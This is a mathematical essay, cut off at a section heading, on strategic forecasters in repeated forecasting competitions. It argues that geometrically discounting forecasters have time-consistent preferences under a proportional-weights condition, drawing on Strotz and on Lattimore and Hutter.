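# Next-round and discounted preferences of strategic forecasters: when a reporting plan and a later decision disagree

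## How forecasters are selected and how they value future selections

In a forecasting competition, several people state probabilities for a set of events, and an organiser picks one forecaster according to how well their probabilities fitted the outcomes. Some competitions have a single pick at the end, with a prize attached. In others, the organiser picks a forecaster every round, uses that person's forecast, sees the outcome, and tries to choose better next time. Computer scientists call the study of this repeated version online learning with strategic experts, where "online" means that the data arrive one round at a time.

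*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) mentions the Good Judgment Project, a competitor in a geopolitical forecasting contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project gave its top 2% of forecasters perks such as paid conference travel, and some of them now work for a spin-off company. A forecaster who wants such benefits has a reason to make the report most likely to get her selected, which may differ from the probability she believes. When selections recur, she also has to weigh them against each other, such as one next week against one at the end of the season. She may decide today what to report next month, then prefer a different report when the time comes.

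Economists call preferences time-inconsistent when they produce that kind of change of mind. In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) presented a model that allows for forecasters with such preferences and named two examples: a forecaster who cares only about the next selection, and one who discounts later selections by a constant factor per round. Whether both are in fact time-inconsistent depends on the details of the model, beginning with what happens in a single round.

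### One round

There are $T$ rounds, and each has one yes-or-no event. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster holds a belief $p$, which is the probability she really assigns to the event, and states a report $r$. The organiser sees $r$ and never sees $p$. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, set out the sequence like this:

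1. The organiser draws one forecaster at random, using the current selection probabilities, and pays her a dollar.
2. Every forecaster reports a probability for this round's event.
3. The organiser issues a forecast, either by adopting the drawn forecaster's report or by averaging all the reports with the selection probabilities as weights.
4. The outcome becomes known, and with it the score of every report.
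5. The organiser computes new selection probabilities for the next round from the reports and outcomes so far.

The draw for round $t$ comes before the reports of round $t$. So whatever a forecaster reports in round $t$, it can change her chances only in round $t+1$ and after. That would leave her with nothing to play for in the last round, so Frongillo and colleagues add one more selection, in round $T+1$, after all the events are over. (Komiyama and colleagues pay a dollar for that one as well.)

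Two assumptions in the 2021 model are important for reporting plans. Each forecaster believes that the events are independent of one another, so she learns nothing about the event of round 2 from the outcome of round 1. Her beliefs are also immutable, meaning that they don't change over time or in response to her rivals' reports. She therefore knows in round 1 what she will believe in round 5. If she later departs from the report she planned for round 5, a change in her beliefs about the event can't be the reason.

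### The quadratic score

The organiser needs a way to grade a report once the outcome is in. The usual choice is the quadratic score, which goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950:

$$S(r,y) = 1-(y-r)^2$$

If an event happens, a report of 1 scores 1 and a report of 0 scores 0. A report of 0.5 scores 0.75 whether or not the event happens.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7, and suppose that the score is itself the prize, at a dollar per point. If she reports 0.7 she scores 0.91 when the event happens and 0.51 when it doesn't, which by her own lights averages out at 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 0.9 gets her 0.99 or 0.19, an average of 0.75. Reporting 1 gets her 1 or 0, an average of 0.70. Shading down to 0.5 gives 0.75 for certain. Honesty is the best of these, and the algebra shows that it's the best of all possible reports. Her expected score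 is

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2] = 1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2$$

The report appears only in the last term, a penalty equal to the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only at $r=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One example is $1-|y-r|$, which penalises the absolute distance between report and outcome. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is $0.3+0.4r$, which is highest at $r=1$. A forecaster scored this way does best by rounding every belief to 0 or 1. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) makes this point for the equivalent loss function. The quadratic score is therefore not an arbitrary choice. When it is used, any remaining reason to misreport must come from something other than the scoring of a single forecast.

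### What changes when selection is the prize

It comes from the competition. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters and one event whose true probability is 0.5. The forecaster with the highest score wins. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1.

| Forecaster | Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
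| Alice | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Charlie | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Alice has by far the highest expected score but no chance of winning, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. Frongillo and colleagues have her switch to a report of 0 or 1, which raises her chance of winning from 0 to 0.5. They write that she can win only with one of those two reports, but any report above 0.9 or below 0.1 would work, because it would put her closest to the outcome in one of the two cases. Switching to 1 lowers her expected score by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5, but this doesn't matter to her because she isn't paid for her score.

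Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that honesty can fail to be the winning strategy even with many events, contrary to the folklore that luck then evens out. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, always 0.9 or 0.1, while her rivals know nothing and believe 0.5 throughout. We can relabel the outcomes so that her belief is always 0.9, and suppose that the rivals report 0.5. Under the quadratic score, someone who reports a constant $a$ above 0.5 beats them whenever the share of events that happen exceeds $(a+0.5)/2$. If she reports her belief of 0.9, she needs more than 70% of the events to happen. If she hedges to 0.7, she needs only more than 60%, so the hedged report wins whenever the honest one does, and in some other cases.

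A forecaster who is behind is tempted to exaggerate so that her score varies more, while one who is far ahead is tempted to hedge so that it varies less. Monroe and colleagues compare this to sport, where the losing team starts taking long shots and the leading team slows the game down. The gain can be small. In the example above, with 32 events, an honest expert already wins more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging raises her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants stay close to honest if each thinks she has a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure what the other will report.

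### Two ways of turning scores into selections

A selection rule is whatever procedure the organiser uses to get from past reports and outcomes to selection probabilities. (The papers say "mechanism" or "algorithm".) Two of them come up constantly. Both start from each forecaster's total score so far,

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} S(r_{i\tau}, y_\tau)$$

where $r_{i\tau}$ is forecaster $i$'s report in round $\tau$ and $y_\tau$ is that round's outcome.

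The highest-total-score rule selects the forecaster with the largest $F_i$ with probability 1. If several tie for the lead, they share the probability equally. Alice lost under this rule, and most real competitions use it. Researchers have known about its incentive problem for years and have proposed replacements. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving forecasters something like lottery tickets whose odds improve with relative accuracy. But Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues report in *WOMAC* (2025) that organisers still strongly prefer the highest-score rule, and that they know of no meaningful competition that has used one of the randomised alternatives. They attribute this partly to organisers wanting the scores to determine the winner without a draw.

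Multiplicative weights is the second rule. It does use a draw, and gives forecaster $i$ the probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta F_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta F_j}}$$

Here $\eta$ (eta) is a positive number, set in advance by the organiser, that controls how strongly the rule responds to differences in score. When $\eta$ is near 0, every forecaster has nearly the same chance of being selected, whatever they report. As $\eta$ grows, the rule approaches the highest-total-score rule.

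With $\eta=0.1$, applying the formula to the same three reports gives Alice a 33.7% chance of selection after the event if she reports 0.5, whatever the outcome. If she reports 1, her chance is 34.2% when the event happens and 32.0% when it doesn't, an average of 33.1%, so honesty is now the better choice. With $\eta=20$, she again gains by misreporting, because an honest report gives her a 0.8% chance and a report of 1 raises it to 27%. Frongillo and colleagues explain why a small $\eta$ helps. The denominator hardly changes in response to one report, and the numerator is nearly linear in the score, so a forecaster who maximises her chance of selection comes close to maximising her expected quadratic score, which is highest when she reports honestly.

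Much of the theory concerns the difference between selection rules that are exactly truthful and those that are only nearly so. A selection rule is truthful if reporting her belief is optimal for a forecaster whatever the others report, and strictly truthful if no other report does as well. The highest-total-score rule is not truthful. Multiplicative weights isn't either, but it is close enough to support guarantees of its own.

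When a rule isn't truthful, an analyst needs another way to predict what forecasters will do. Frongillo and colleagues cautiously assume only that nobody uses a dominated strategy. A report is dominated, in the strict sense they use throughout, if some other single report gives the forecaster a strictly better chance of winning whatever her rivals do. This condition is demanding. Under the highest-score rule, a report of 1 beats a report of 0.5 for Alice when Bob is at 0.9 and Charlie at 0.1. But suppose Bob reports 1 and Charlie 0.9. Now a report of 0.5 wins whenever the event fails to happen, which is half the time, while a report of 1 can only tie with Bob when the event happens, which gives Alice a one-quarter chance of winning. So the report of 1 doesn't dominate the report of 0.5. The assumption is attractive because it requires little of the forecaster, who can drop a dominated report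 without guessing what her rivals will do.

The organiser, for their part, wants good forecasts. The standard measure compares the forecasts they ended up using with those of the best single forecaster in hindsight, and when forecasters may misreport, the comparison should be with what that forecaster believed:

$$\text{regret against beliefs} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} S(p_{it},y_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i \pi_i(t)\,S(r_{it},y_t)$$

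The first term is the total score that the best forecaster's beliefs would have earned. The second is the expected total score of the reports the organiser selected, where $\pi_i(t)$ is the probability of selecting forecaster $i$ in round $t$. If the best forecaster's beliefs would have scored 80 over 100 rounds and the selected reports score 74 on average, the regret is 6, or 0.06 per round. A rule has "no regret" if regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Measuring regret against reports instead of beliefs would be a much weaker test, because if every forecaster exaggerated in the same way, an organiser could match the best of the reports and still fail to use most of what the forecasters knew.

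### What a forecaster is trying to maximise

None of this settles what "better for the forecaster" means when many selections are still to come. The definition used in the literature has changed several times in eight years.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers began this line of work in 2017 by asking how pollsters respond to being rated. FiveThirtyEight, an American election-forecasting site, rated pollsters publicly and gave the better ones more influence over its own forecast. In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, the organiser keeps a weight for each forecaster and after every round multiplies it by a factor that depends only on her own report and the outcome. She wants her expected weight after the current round to be as large as possible. Her existing weight is already fixed, so she maximises the expected factor, and they show that she reports honestly exactly when the factor is a proper score.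 The quadratic score already gives her a reason to report honestly, so they spend most of their effort on the absolute loss, which does not.

Freeman and colleagues thought unnormalised weight was the wrong objective for a forecaster. Reputation is mostly relative, but in the 2017 model doubling everyone's weight makes every forecaster better off, even though none of them gains influence over the forecast. They therefore had each forecaster maximise her normalised weight, which is her weight divided by the total and equals her probability of selection in the next round.

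That division brings the incentive problem back, even with the quadratic score. In Freeman and colleagues' example, a forecaster believes 0.5, at least two rivals all report 0, and everyone starts with equal weight. If the event happens, the rivals lose heavily, the total weight shrinks, and a given amount of extra weight gives her a larger share of it. If the event doesn't happen, the rivals lose nothing, and the same amount gives her a smaller share. So she does best to report above 0.5, favoring the outcome in which extra weight raises her share more. (Their update rule multiplies weights by $1-\eta\times\text{loss}$ instead of using the exponential formula above, but the effect is the same.) With two rivals and the exponential formula, her best report is about 0.508 for $\eta=0.1$ and 0.537 for $\eta=0.5$. In the first case, misreporting raises her selection probability by only between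 one and two millionths.

Freeman and colleagues found a rule that is truthful for a forecaster who cares only about the next selection. They acknowledged the limits of that assumption and showed that the rule stops being truthful when she looks further ahead, because a slightly dishonest report now can help her two rounds later. Komiyama and colleagues go further, arguing that it makes little sense to assume forecasters think only about the next round when the organiser awards the only prize after the last one.

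Frongillo and colleagues had by then stopped choosing. Instead of fixing how far ahead a forecaster looks, they let her value the coming selections in any way she likes, and let that valuation change from round to round. In round $t$ she maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c(t,s)\,\pi(s)$$

where $\pi(s)$ is her chance of selection in round $s$, and $c(t,s)$ says how much she cares, in round $t$, about being the one selected in round $s$. These $c(t,s)$ are her round weights. They can't be negative, and in each round at least one has to be positive, so that she always cares about some selection still to come. She takes the expectation over the outcomes according to her own beliefs. Komiyama and colleagues adopt the same form in 2025.

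The first index is the unusual part. An ordinary utility function would have one weight for each selection, full stop. Here a selection in round 4 can matter a lot to her in round 1, hardly at all in round 2, and a lot again in round 3. The form covers a wide range of people. With three rounds of reports, and therefore selections in rounds 2, 3 and 4, six of them look like this:

| Forecaster | Weights in round 1 on selection in rounds 2, 3, 4 | Weights in round 2 on selection in rounds 3, 4 | Weight in round 3 on selection in round 4 |
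|---|---|---|---|
| Next-round | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Two-round | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Equal weight on every round | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Final round only | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Geometric | $\delta$, $\delta^2$, $\delta^3$ | $\delta$, $\delta^2$ | $\delta$ |
| Present-biased | 1, $b\delta$, $b\delta^2$ | 1, $b\delta$ | 1 |

Freeman and colleagues studied the next-round forecaster, whom the papers call "myopic". The forecaster with equal weights wants to be selected in as many rounds as possible. Komiyama and colleagues call the forecaster who cares only about the final round an "all's well that ends well" expert. The geometric forecaster multiplies the value of a selection by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for every round she has to wait, so with $\delta=0.9$ the next three selections are worth 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73 to her.

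Nobody in these papers singles out the two-round and the present-biased forecaster, but the form allows both. The two-round forecaster always counts the next two selections equally and ignores whatever comes after. The present-biased one follows a pattern that economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting: she treats the very next selection as special and marks down everything later by an extra factor $b$, also between 0 and 1, on top of the ordinary discount. With $b=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$ her weights in round 1 are 1, 0.45 and about 0.41. (Set $\delta=1$ and they are simply 1, $b$, $b$.)

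Round weights can change a forecaster's choice even when nothing else changes. Suppose she has two ways of reporting in round 1. The cautious one gives her chances of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in the three coming selections, and the bold one gives her 0.36, 0.30 and 0.30. The next-round forecaster compares 0.30 with 0.36 and chooses the bold option. With equal weights the totals are 1.00 for caution and 0.96 for boldness, so she chooses caution. The forecaster who wants only the final selection also chooses caution, by 0.40 to 0.30. The two-round forecaster chooses the bold option, by 0.66 to 0.60. The geometric forecaster's choice depends on how impatient she is. With $\delta=0.9$ she narrowly prefers caution, by about 0.80 to 0.79, and with $\delta=0.5$ she prefers the bold option. Present bias can also lead her to choose the bold option. At $\delta=0.9$ and $b=0.5$ she prefers it by about 0.62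 to 0.60, although a geometric forecaster with the same $\delta$ prefers caution.

In the table, the forecaster with equal weights assigns the round-4 selection a value of 1 in each of rounds 1, 2 and 3. The next-round forecaster values it at 0 in rounds 1 and 2 and at 1 in round 3. The geometric forecaster values it at $\delta^3$ in round 1, $\delta^2$ in round 2 and $\delta$ in round 3. Frongillo and colleagues count preferences as consistent only if these values do not change between rounds, so they classify both next-round and discounted preferences as inconsistent. However, a weaker requirement is enough to keep a plan optimal.

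### Plans and decisions

In the model of Frongillo and colleagues, a forecaster makes a new plan in every round. In round $t$, she takes the other forecasters' reports as given and plans one numerical report for each round from $t$ to $T$. She chooses the reports that maximise the weighted sum of her selection chances, using the weights she has in round $t$. She then makes only the first planned report. In round $t+1$, she replaces the plan with a new one, using the weights she has by then.

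With three rounds it might go like this:

| When she plans | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In round 1 | **0.70** | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| In round 2 | | **0.65** | 0.20 |
| In round 3 | | | **0.25** |

The organiser sees 0.70, 0.65 and 0.25, the numbers in bold. The other three are intentions that only the forecaster knows. In round 1 she planned to report 0.60 in round 2, but she reported 0.65. Her round 3 report also differed from her plan. Her strategy for the whole game is the full set of lists, all six numbers, and Frongillo and colleagues call it undominated only if every list is undominated by the standards of the round in which she wrote it. A forecaster can meet this condition in every round and still never report what she had planned.

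Each list is a fixed plan that names one number per later round. It can't contain an instruction such as "report 0.6 if I'm ahead by then, and 0.8 if I'm behind". A plan with such instructions is called a contingent plan, and game theorists would normally allow it, since a forecaster in round 2 knows how round 1 turned out and can act on it. In the 2021 model, she can write a new list after seeing the outcome, but she can't allow for the outcome in advance. Frongillo and colleagues left out contingent plans because they judged that combining them with preferences that may shift over time would make the model too complex. They only conjecture that their results for rules like multiplicative weights would still hold if contingent plans were allowed.

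## When a plan stays optimal: geometric discounting and proportional weights

Frongillo and colleagues call next-round preferences and geometric discounting, with weights $c(t,s)=\delta^{s-t}$, "inconsistent cases", in which a forecaster's plan for a later round may not match the report she makes when that round comes. For consistent preferences, which they also call rational, they require

$$c(t,s)=c(1,s)\quad\text{for all } t<s.$$

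The label matters because, when preferences are consistent, they replace the forecaster's successive plans with a single list of reports that she writes in round 1. The competition then becomes an ordinary game in which all the players commit to their reports at the start. Their requirement that the weights be equal needlessly excludes the discounting forecaster from this simplification. Equal weights are enough for consistency, but so is a much weaker condition, which geometric discounting meets.

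### The same trade-off, seen from two rounds

Suppose $\delta=0.9$ and there are three rounds of reports. In round 1, the forecaster's weights on selection in rounds 2, 3 and 4 are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. In round 2, her weights on selection in rounds 3 and 4 are 0.9 and 0.81. Both weights have gone up, so the equality fails, but the ratio between them is still about 1.11 (0.81/0.729 in round 1 and 0.9/0.81 in round 2). In either round, she would give up one percentage point of her chance of selection in round 3 for more than about 1.11 points in round 4.

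Say that she can make one of two reports in round 2. The steady one gives her a chance of 0.40 in round 3 and 0.40 in round 4, and the risky one gives her 0.30 and 0.50. With her round-2 weights the steady report is worth 0.684 and the risky one 0.675. With her round-1 weights they are worth 0.6156 and 0.6075. Each round-1 figure is 0.9 times the corresponding round-2 figure, so the order can't change. (Her round-1 total also includes 0.9 times her chance of selection in round 2. The organiser makes that draw before she reports in round 2, so it adds the same amount to both options.)

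The algebra is one line:

$$\delta^{s-t}=\delta^{s-1}\times\delta^{-(t-1)}$$

The second factor depends on the round in which she is deciding, not on the selection she is valuing. It therefore multiplies all her weights in that round by the same positive number, which changes none of her choices. Another forecaster, who puts weight $\delta^{s-1}$ on selection in round $s$ and never revises it, satisfies the 2021 equality exactly. In each round, her weights differ from the discounting forecaster's only by this common factor, so the two make the same choices.

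The rising weights can also reflect new information rather than a change of taste. Suppose the forecaster values every selection equally, but there is a 10% chance after each round that the organiser shuts the competition down. In round 1 she gives the round-3 selection an 81% chance of taking place and the round-4 selection 72.9%. If the competition reaches round 2, these chances rise by the same factor, to 90% and 81%, because she has learned that it survived one round.

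### The condition

In general, what matters is that the later weights are a positive multiple of the earlier ones. For each round $t$ there must be a number $\alpha_t>0$ such that

$$c(t,s)=\alpha_t\,c(1,s)\quad\text{for } s=t+1,\dots,T+1$$

The multiple can be different in each round, but within a round it has to be the same for every selection still open. The 2021 equality is the special case $\alpha_t=1$, and geometric discounting has $\alpha_t=\delta^{-(t-1)}$. With three rounds of reports, most of the work is in comparing the weights of rounds 1 and 2 on the last two selections:

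| Forecaster | Round-1 weights on selection in rounds 3, 4 | Round-2 weights on selection in rounds 3, 4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every round | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Final round only | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Geometric | $\delta^2$, $\delta^3$ | $\delta$, $\delta^2$ | $1/\delta$ |
| Present-biased ($b<1$) | $b\delta$, $b\delta^2$ | 1, $b\delta$ | none |
| Two-round | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | none |
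| Next-round | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | none |

Of the two 2021 examples, the discounted forecaster meets the proportional-weights condition, but the next-round forecaster fails it in an unusual way that involves the zeros in its weights.

### Why proportional weights are enough

Let the forecaster make a contingent plan in round 1, and suppose the plan is optimal by her round-1 weights. Round $t$ arrives after some history $h$ of reports and outcomes. Write $E[\pi(s)\mid h,\sigma]$ for her expected chance of selection in round $s$ if she follows plan $\sigma$ from there. By her round-$t$ weights, the rest of the plan is worth

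$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c(t,s)\,E[\pi(s)\mid h,\sigma]\;=\;\alpha_t\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c(1,s)\,E[\pi(s)\mid h,\sigma]$$

The right-hand side is her round-1 valuation of the same thing, times a positive constant, so any other way of continuing after $h$ that looks better to her now also looked better by her round-1 weights.

But then she could have written the better continuation into the original plan in round 1, to be used only if $h$ occurred. This would not have changed the plan after any other history, or her selection chances up to round $t$, which reports from round $t$ onwards can't affect. It would have raised the plan's value by the improvement after $h$ multiplied by the probability of $h$. That contradicts the assumption that the plan was optimal, so no better continuation exists.

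This argument requires her beliefs about the remaining events to be the same in round $t$ as in round 1, which the 2021 assumptions of immutable beliefs and independent events ensure. She must also have given $h$ positive probability. If she was certain that an event would happen and it doesn't, her round-1 plan could have been optimal whatever reports it specified for that case, so it stays optimal only if she also planned optimally there. Finally, the plan must be contingent. With a fixed list of numbers, she couldn't change her report after $h$ without also changing it after every other history, so the substitution would not be possible.

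### Why nothing weaker will do

Suppose the condition fails in some round $k$, and set zero weights aside for a moment. Then two of the selections still open, in rounds $a$ and $b$, have changed their relative value to her:

$$\frac{c(1,b)}{c(1,a)}\neq\frac{c(k,b)}{c(k,a)}$$

Let $x$ be a number strictly between these two ratios, and let $m$ be a positive number small enough that $mx$ and $m$ are both at most 1. The organiser announces a selection rule based on the forecaster's report in round $k$. If she reports 0.5 or more, she has a chance $mx$ of selection in round $a$ and none in round $b$. If she reports less than 0.5, she has no chance in round $a$ and a chance $m$ in round $b$. The organiser selects a rival in all other rounds, and nothing else the forecaster reports affects her chances. Frongillo and colleagues allow selection probabilities to be any function of past reports and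 outcomes, so their model permits this rule.

In round 1, she values a high report in round $k$ at $mx\,c(1,a)$ and a low one at $m\,c(1,b)$, so she plans a high report exactly when $x$ exceeds $c(1,b)/c(1,a)$. When round $k$ comes, she prefers a high report exactly when $x$ exceeds $c(k,b)/c(k,a)$. Since $x$ lies between the two ratios, only one of these conditions holds, and she departs from her plan. The rule ignores outcomes, so new information can't cause the departure, and contingent plans wouldn't prevent it. The construction fails for a geometric forecaster because both ratios equal $\delta^{b-a}$, leaving no $x$ between them.

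The proof shows that a forecaster with non-proportional weights would abandon her plan under some rule, but it uses a competition that no organiser would run, and she may never meet such a rule. For example, if honest reporting maximises a present-biased forecaster's chance in every later round at once, she plans to report honestly and then does so.

Zero weights need a separate argument because the ratios may not exist. Suppose that in round 1 she puts no weight on selection in round $b$ but some weight on another open selection, in round $a$, and that in round $k$ she does put weight on selection in round $b$. Let a high report give her a tiny chance of selection in round $a$, and a low report a large chance of selection in round $b$. In round 1 she plans the high report, since the low one gets her nothing she values. In round $k$ she prefers the low report, provided the chance in round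 $a$ is small enough. A similar construction works if she valued selection in round $b$ at first and later stopped. Under the model, she must still value some open selection in round $k$, so the organiser can let one report give a tiny chance of that selection and the other a large chance of selection in round $b$.

That leaves a forecaster who in round 1 doesn't care about any of the selections still open in round $k$. In round 1, all reports for round $k$ look equally good to her, but when she reaches round $k$, some of them look bad. The next-round forecaster, for example, fails the condition even though she never had a preference among later reports to reverse.

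In round $T$ only the selection in round $T+1$ is left, and the model requires the forecaster to give it positive weight. By proportionality, she must also have given it positive weight in round 1, so a forecaster who doesn't look as far ahead as the final selection in round 1 violates proportionality. With only two rounds of reports, a forecaster with positive weights is always consistent, because in round 2 she has just one selection left and nothing to trade it against.

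### Strotz, Lattimore and Hutter

The result about discounting is much older than the literature on strategic forecasters. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can reconsider the plan at any date. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future date more or less weight. The person's pleasure in drinking champagne next September 26 might depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. A weight based on the birthday stays the same as the day approaches, while a weight based on distance generally changes. In these terms, under the 2021 equality a forecaster's weights can depend on the calendar date but not on how far away it is.

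Strotz asked which weights based on distance in time would lead a person to confirm the old plan on every later date. He found only one kind, $\lambda(t)=k^t$, a constant rate of discount, and called it the harmony case. For example, if 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, someone who decided in 1956 how to divide consumption between them will make the same division in 1957. He also asked more generally how the discount function of one date must be related to that of another. He answered that each must be a positive scalar multiple of the other, so that the multiplier can move outside the integral. This is the proportionality condition, stated for weights that depend only on delay.

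In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) dropped that restriction and let the whole discount function change with the agent's age. They are computer scientists interested in agents that act step by step in an unknown environment. A revised version, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), gives the example of children, who plan a few months or at most years ahead, and adults, who also think of retirement.

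They write $d^k_t$ for the weight that an agent of age $k$ puts on a reward at time $t$. Their theorem is that the weights are time-consistent if and only if for each $k$ there is a number $\alpha_k$ with

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

In terms of round weights, $c(k,t)$ replaces $d^k_t$ and the weights start one step later, because their agent's action at time $k$ can earn a reward at time $k$, whereas a report in round $k$ can first matter in round $k+1$. The 2011 version requires only that $\alpha_k$ be a real number, while the 2013 version requires it to be positive. For forecasters the two requirements are equivalent, because the 2011 definition and the round-weight model both require non-negative weights with at least one positive weight still to come, which means $\alpha_k$ can't be zero or negative.

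A second change in wording matters more. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter called weights consistent if the optimal plan at one age is the optimal plan at every other, with ties broken by an arbitrary rule. In 2013 they compared the whole set of optimal plans. By the later standard, going from indifference to a preference counts as a failure, and that settles the next-round forecaster's status. In both versions the comparison has to hold in all environments, which is what allows them to prove necessity with an artificial choice between a reward at one date and a reward at another. The rule above with the two selections is their construction turned into a forecasting competition. (It isn't a direct application of the theorem, because they assume finitely many actions and a report can be any number between 0 and 1. They need that assumption to make sure that an optimal plan exists.)

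Strotz's harmony case follows when a forecaster's weights depend only on delay, so that $c(t,s)=w(s-t)$. Proportionality between rounds 1 and 2 then means $w(s-2)=\alpha_2\,w(s-1)$ for every open selection. Each additional round of delay therefore multiplies the weight by $1/\alpha_2$, which is geometric discounting with $\delta=1/\alpha_2$. Lattimore and Hutter write geometric discounting as $\gamma^t$, with the calendar date in the exponent, whereas the 2021 paper uses the delay. Their version passes the 2021 test as it stands.

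Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent discounting among functions of delay. People often omit that qualification. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, for instance, credits him with showing that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent discount function. Lattimore and Hutter's power discounting, which puts weight $t^{-\beta}$ on a reward at time $t$, is consistent but not geometric. A forecaster who put weight $1/s^2$ on selection in round $s$ would value selection in round 3 at 16/9 of selection in round 4, whether she was asked in round 1 or round 2. Her preferences would not be consistent if she applied the same formula to delay.

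*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) lists three properties, any two of which imply the third: stationarity, time invariance, and time consistency. Stationarity means that, for a person deciding at a given date, delaying two rewards equally leaves the choice between them unchanged. Time invariance means that only delays matter, whatever the date of decision. Geometric discounting has all three properties, power discounting by calendar date has only time consistency, and non-geometric discounting by delay has only time invariance.

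### What the discount factor changes, and what would break consistency

The value of $\delta$ still affects what a forecaster reports, because it determines how much of her chance in the early rounds she will give up for a better chance later. In the previous section's example, cautious reporting gives her chances of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in the three selections, and bold reporting gives her 0.36, 0.30 and 0.30. Caution lowers her chance by 0.06 in the first selection and raises it by 0.10 in the third, so she prefers it when $0.10\,\delta^3>0.06\,\delta$, which means $\delta$ above about 0.775. Two forecasters with identical beliefs, one with $\delta=0.8$ and the other with $\delta=0.75$, will therefore report differently, though each will stick to her own plan.

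In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows with waiting: 1/2 now, 2/3 after one step, 3/4 after two, 4/5 after three, and so on. With $\delta=0.9$, the discounted values are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so the agent plans to wait two steps. After one step, the values are 0.667 for collecting immediately, 0.675 for waiting one more step and 0.648 for waiting two, so the agent keeps to its plan. With $\delta=0.5$, it collects at once. An agent that weights the current and next rewards equally and ignores everything later always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects.

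Changing $\delta$ from one decision to the next would break consistency. If a forecaster applies 0.9 to all future rounds when deciding in round 1, but 0.5 when deciding in round 2, the value of the round-4 selection falls from 90% to 50% of the value of the round-3 selection. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents of this type and treats each step as having a different objective. Discount factors can differ between intervals without breaking consistency if each interval's factor stays the same whenever she decides. For example, she may discount the wait from round 3 to round 4 more steeply because of a long summer break, as long as she does so from every earlier round. Her weights are then products of the same interval factors, and moving forward a round removes one common factor from all the remaining weights.

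Discounting by delay also fails to keep the weights proportional from round to round unless it is geometric. Hyperbolic discounting gives weight $1/(1+\kappa\,(s-t))$ to a selection $s-t$ rounds away, where the positive number $\kappa$ sets how steeply value falls. With $\kappa=1$, the round-4 selection is worth 75% as much as the round-3 selection when viewed from round 1, but 67% as much when viewed from round 2. Present bias fails similarly because the extra reduction $b$ no longer applies to the round-3 selection once that selection is next.

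A forecaster whose weights stay nearly proportional loses little by changing her plan. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's loss from its own changes of plan, measured by its first set of weights, is at most the sum of the differences between successive sets of weights. Suppose the forecaster's $\delta$ falls from 0.90 in round 1 to 0.89 afterwards. If we rescale her later weights to match the round-1 weight of 0.81 on round 3, her weight on round 4 falls from 0.729 to 0.7209. Her loss can't exceed the difference, 0.0081, which is a hundredth of what a certain selection in round 3 is worth to her in round 1. The rescaling is essential because the same bound, applied to the raw weights $\delta^{s-t}$ of a forecaster who stays at exactly 0.9, comes to 0.261, though she loses nothing.

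### How much of the 2021 classification stands

Frongillo and colleagues are right that the coefficients $\delta^{s-t}$ change from round to round, and they claim only that plans "may not match" decisions. In their model, a mismatch can occur even for a discounting forecaster, because an outcome can make her want to report a different number from the one in her fixed plan.

I don't think this rescues the classification, because new information can upset the fixed plan of any forecaster, including one with equal weights in every round, whom they count as consistent. So it is no reason to classify geometric discounting differently from equal weights. It also limits their claim that, with consistent preferences, optimising in round 1 is compatible with optimising in every other round, so one list of reports is enough. That is correct for contingent plans under either weighting, but it can fail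 under both with fixed lists.

Komiyama and colleagues use the same weights but avoid the problem. They write that the form can capture time-inconsistent preferences because the weights can vary freely with the round of decision. This is true of the form as a whole and doesn't commit them to any claim about discounting.

The misclassification does not affect the 2021 theorems, which cover all the round weights that the model allows, including those of a discounting forecaster. But the correction does simplify how an analyst can model her. The analyst no longer needs to give her a new objective in each round, since the single payoff $\sum_{s=2}^{T+1}\delta^{s-1}\pi(s)$ represents her choices in every round.

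## Three ways a plan and a later decision come apart

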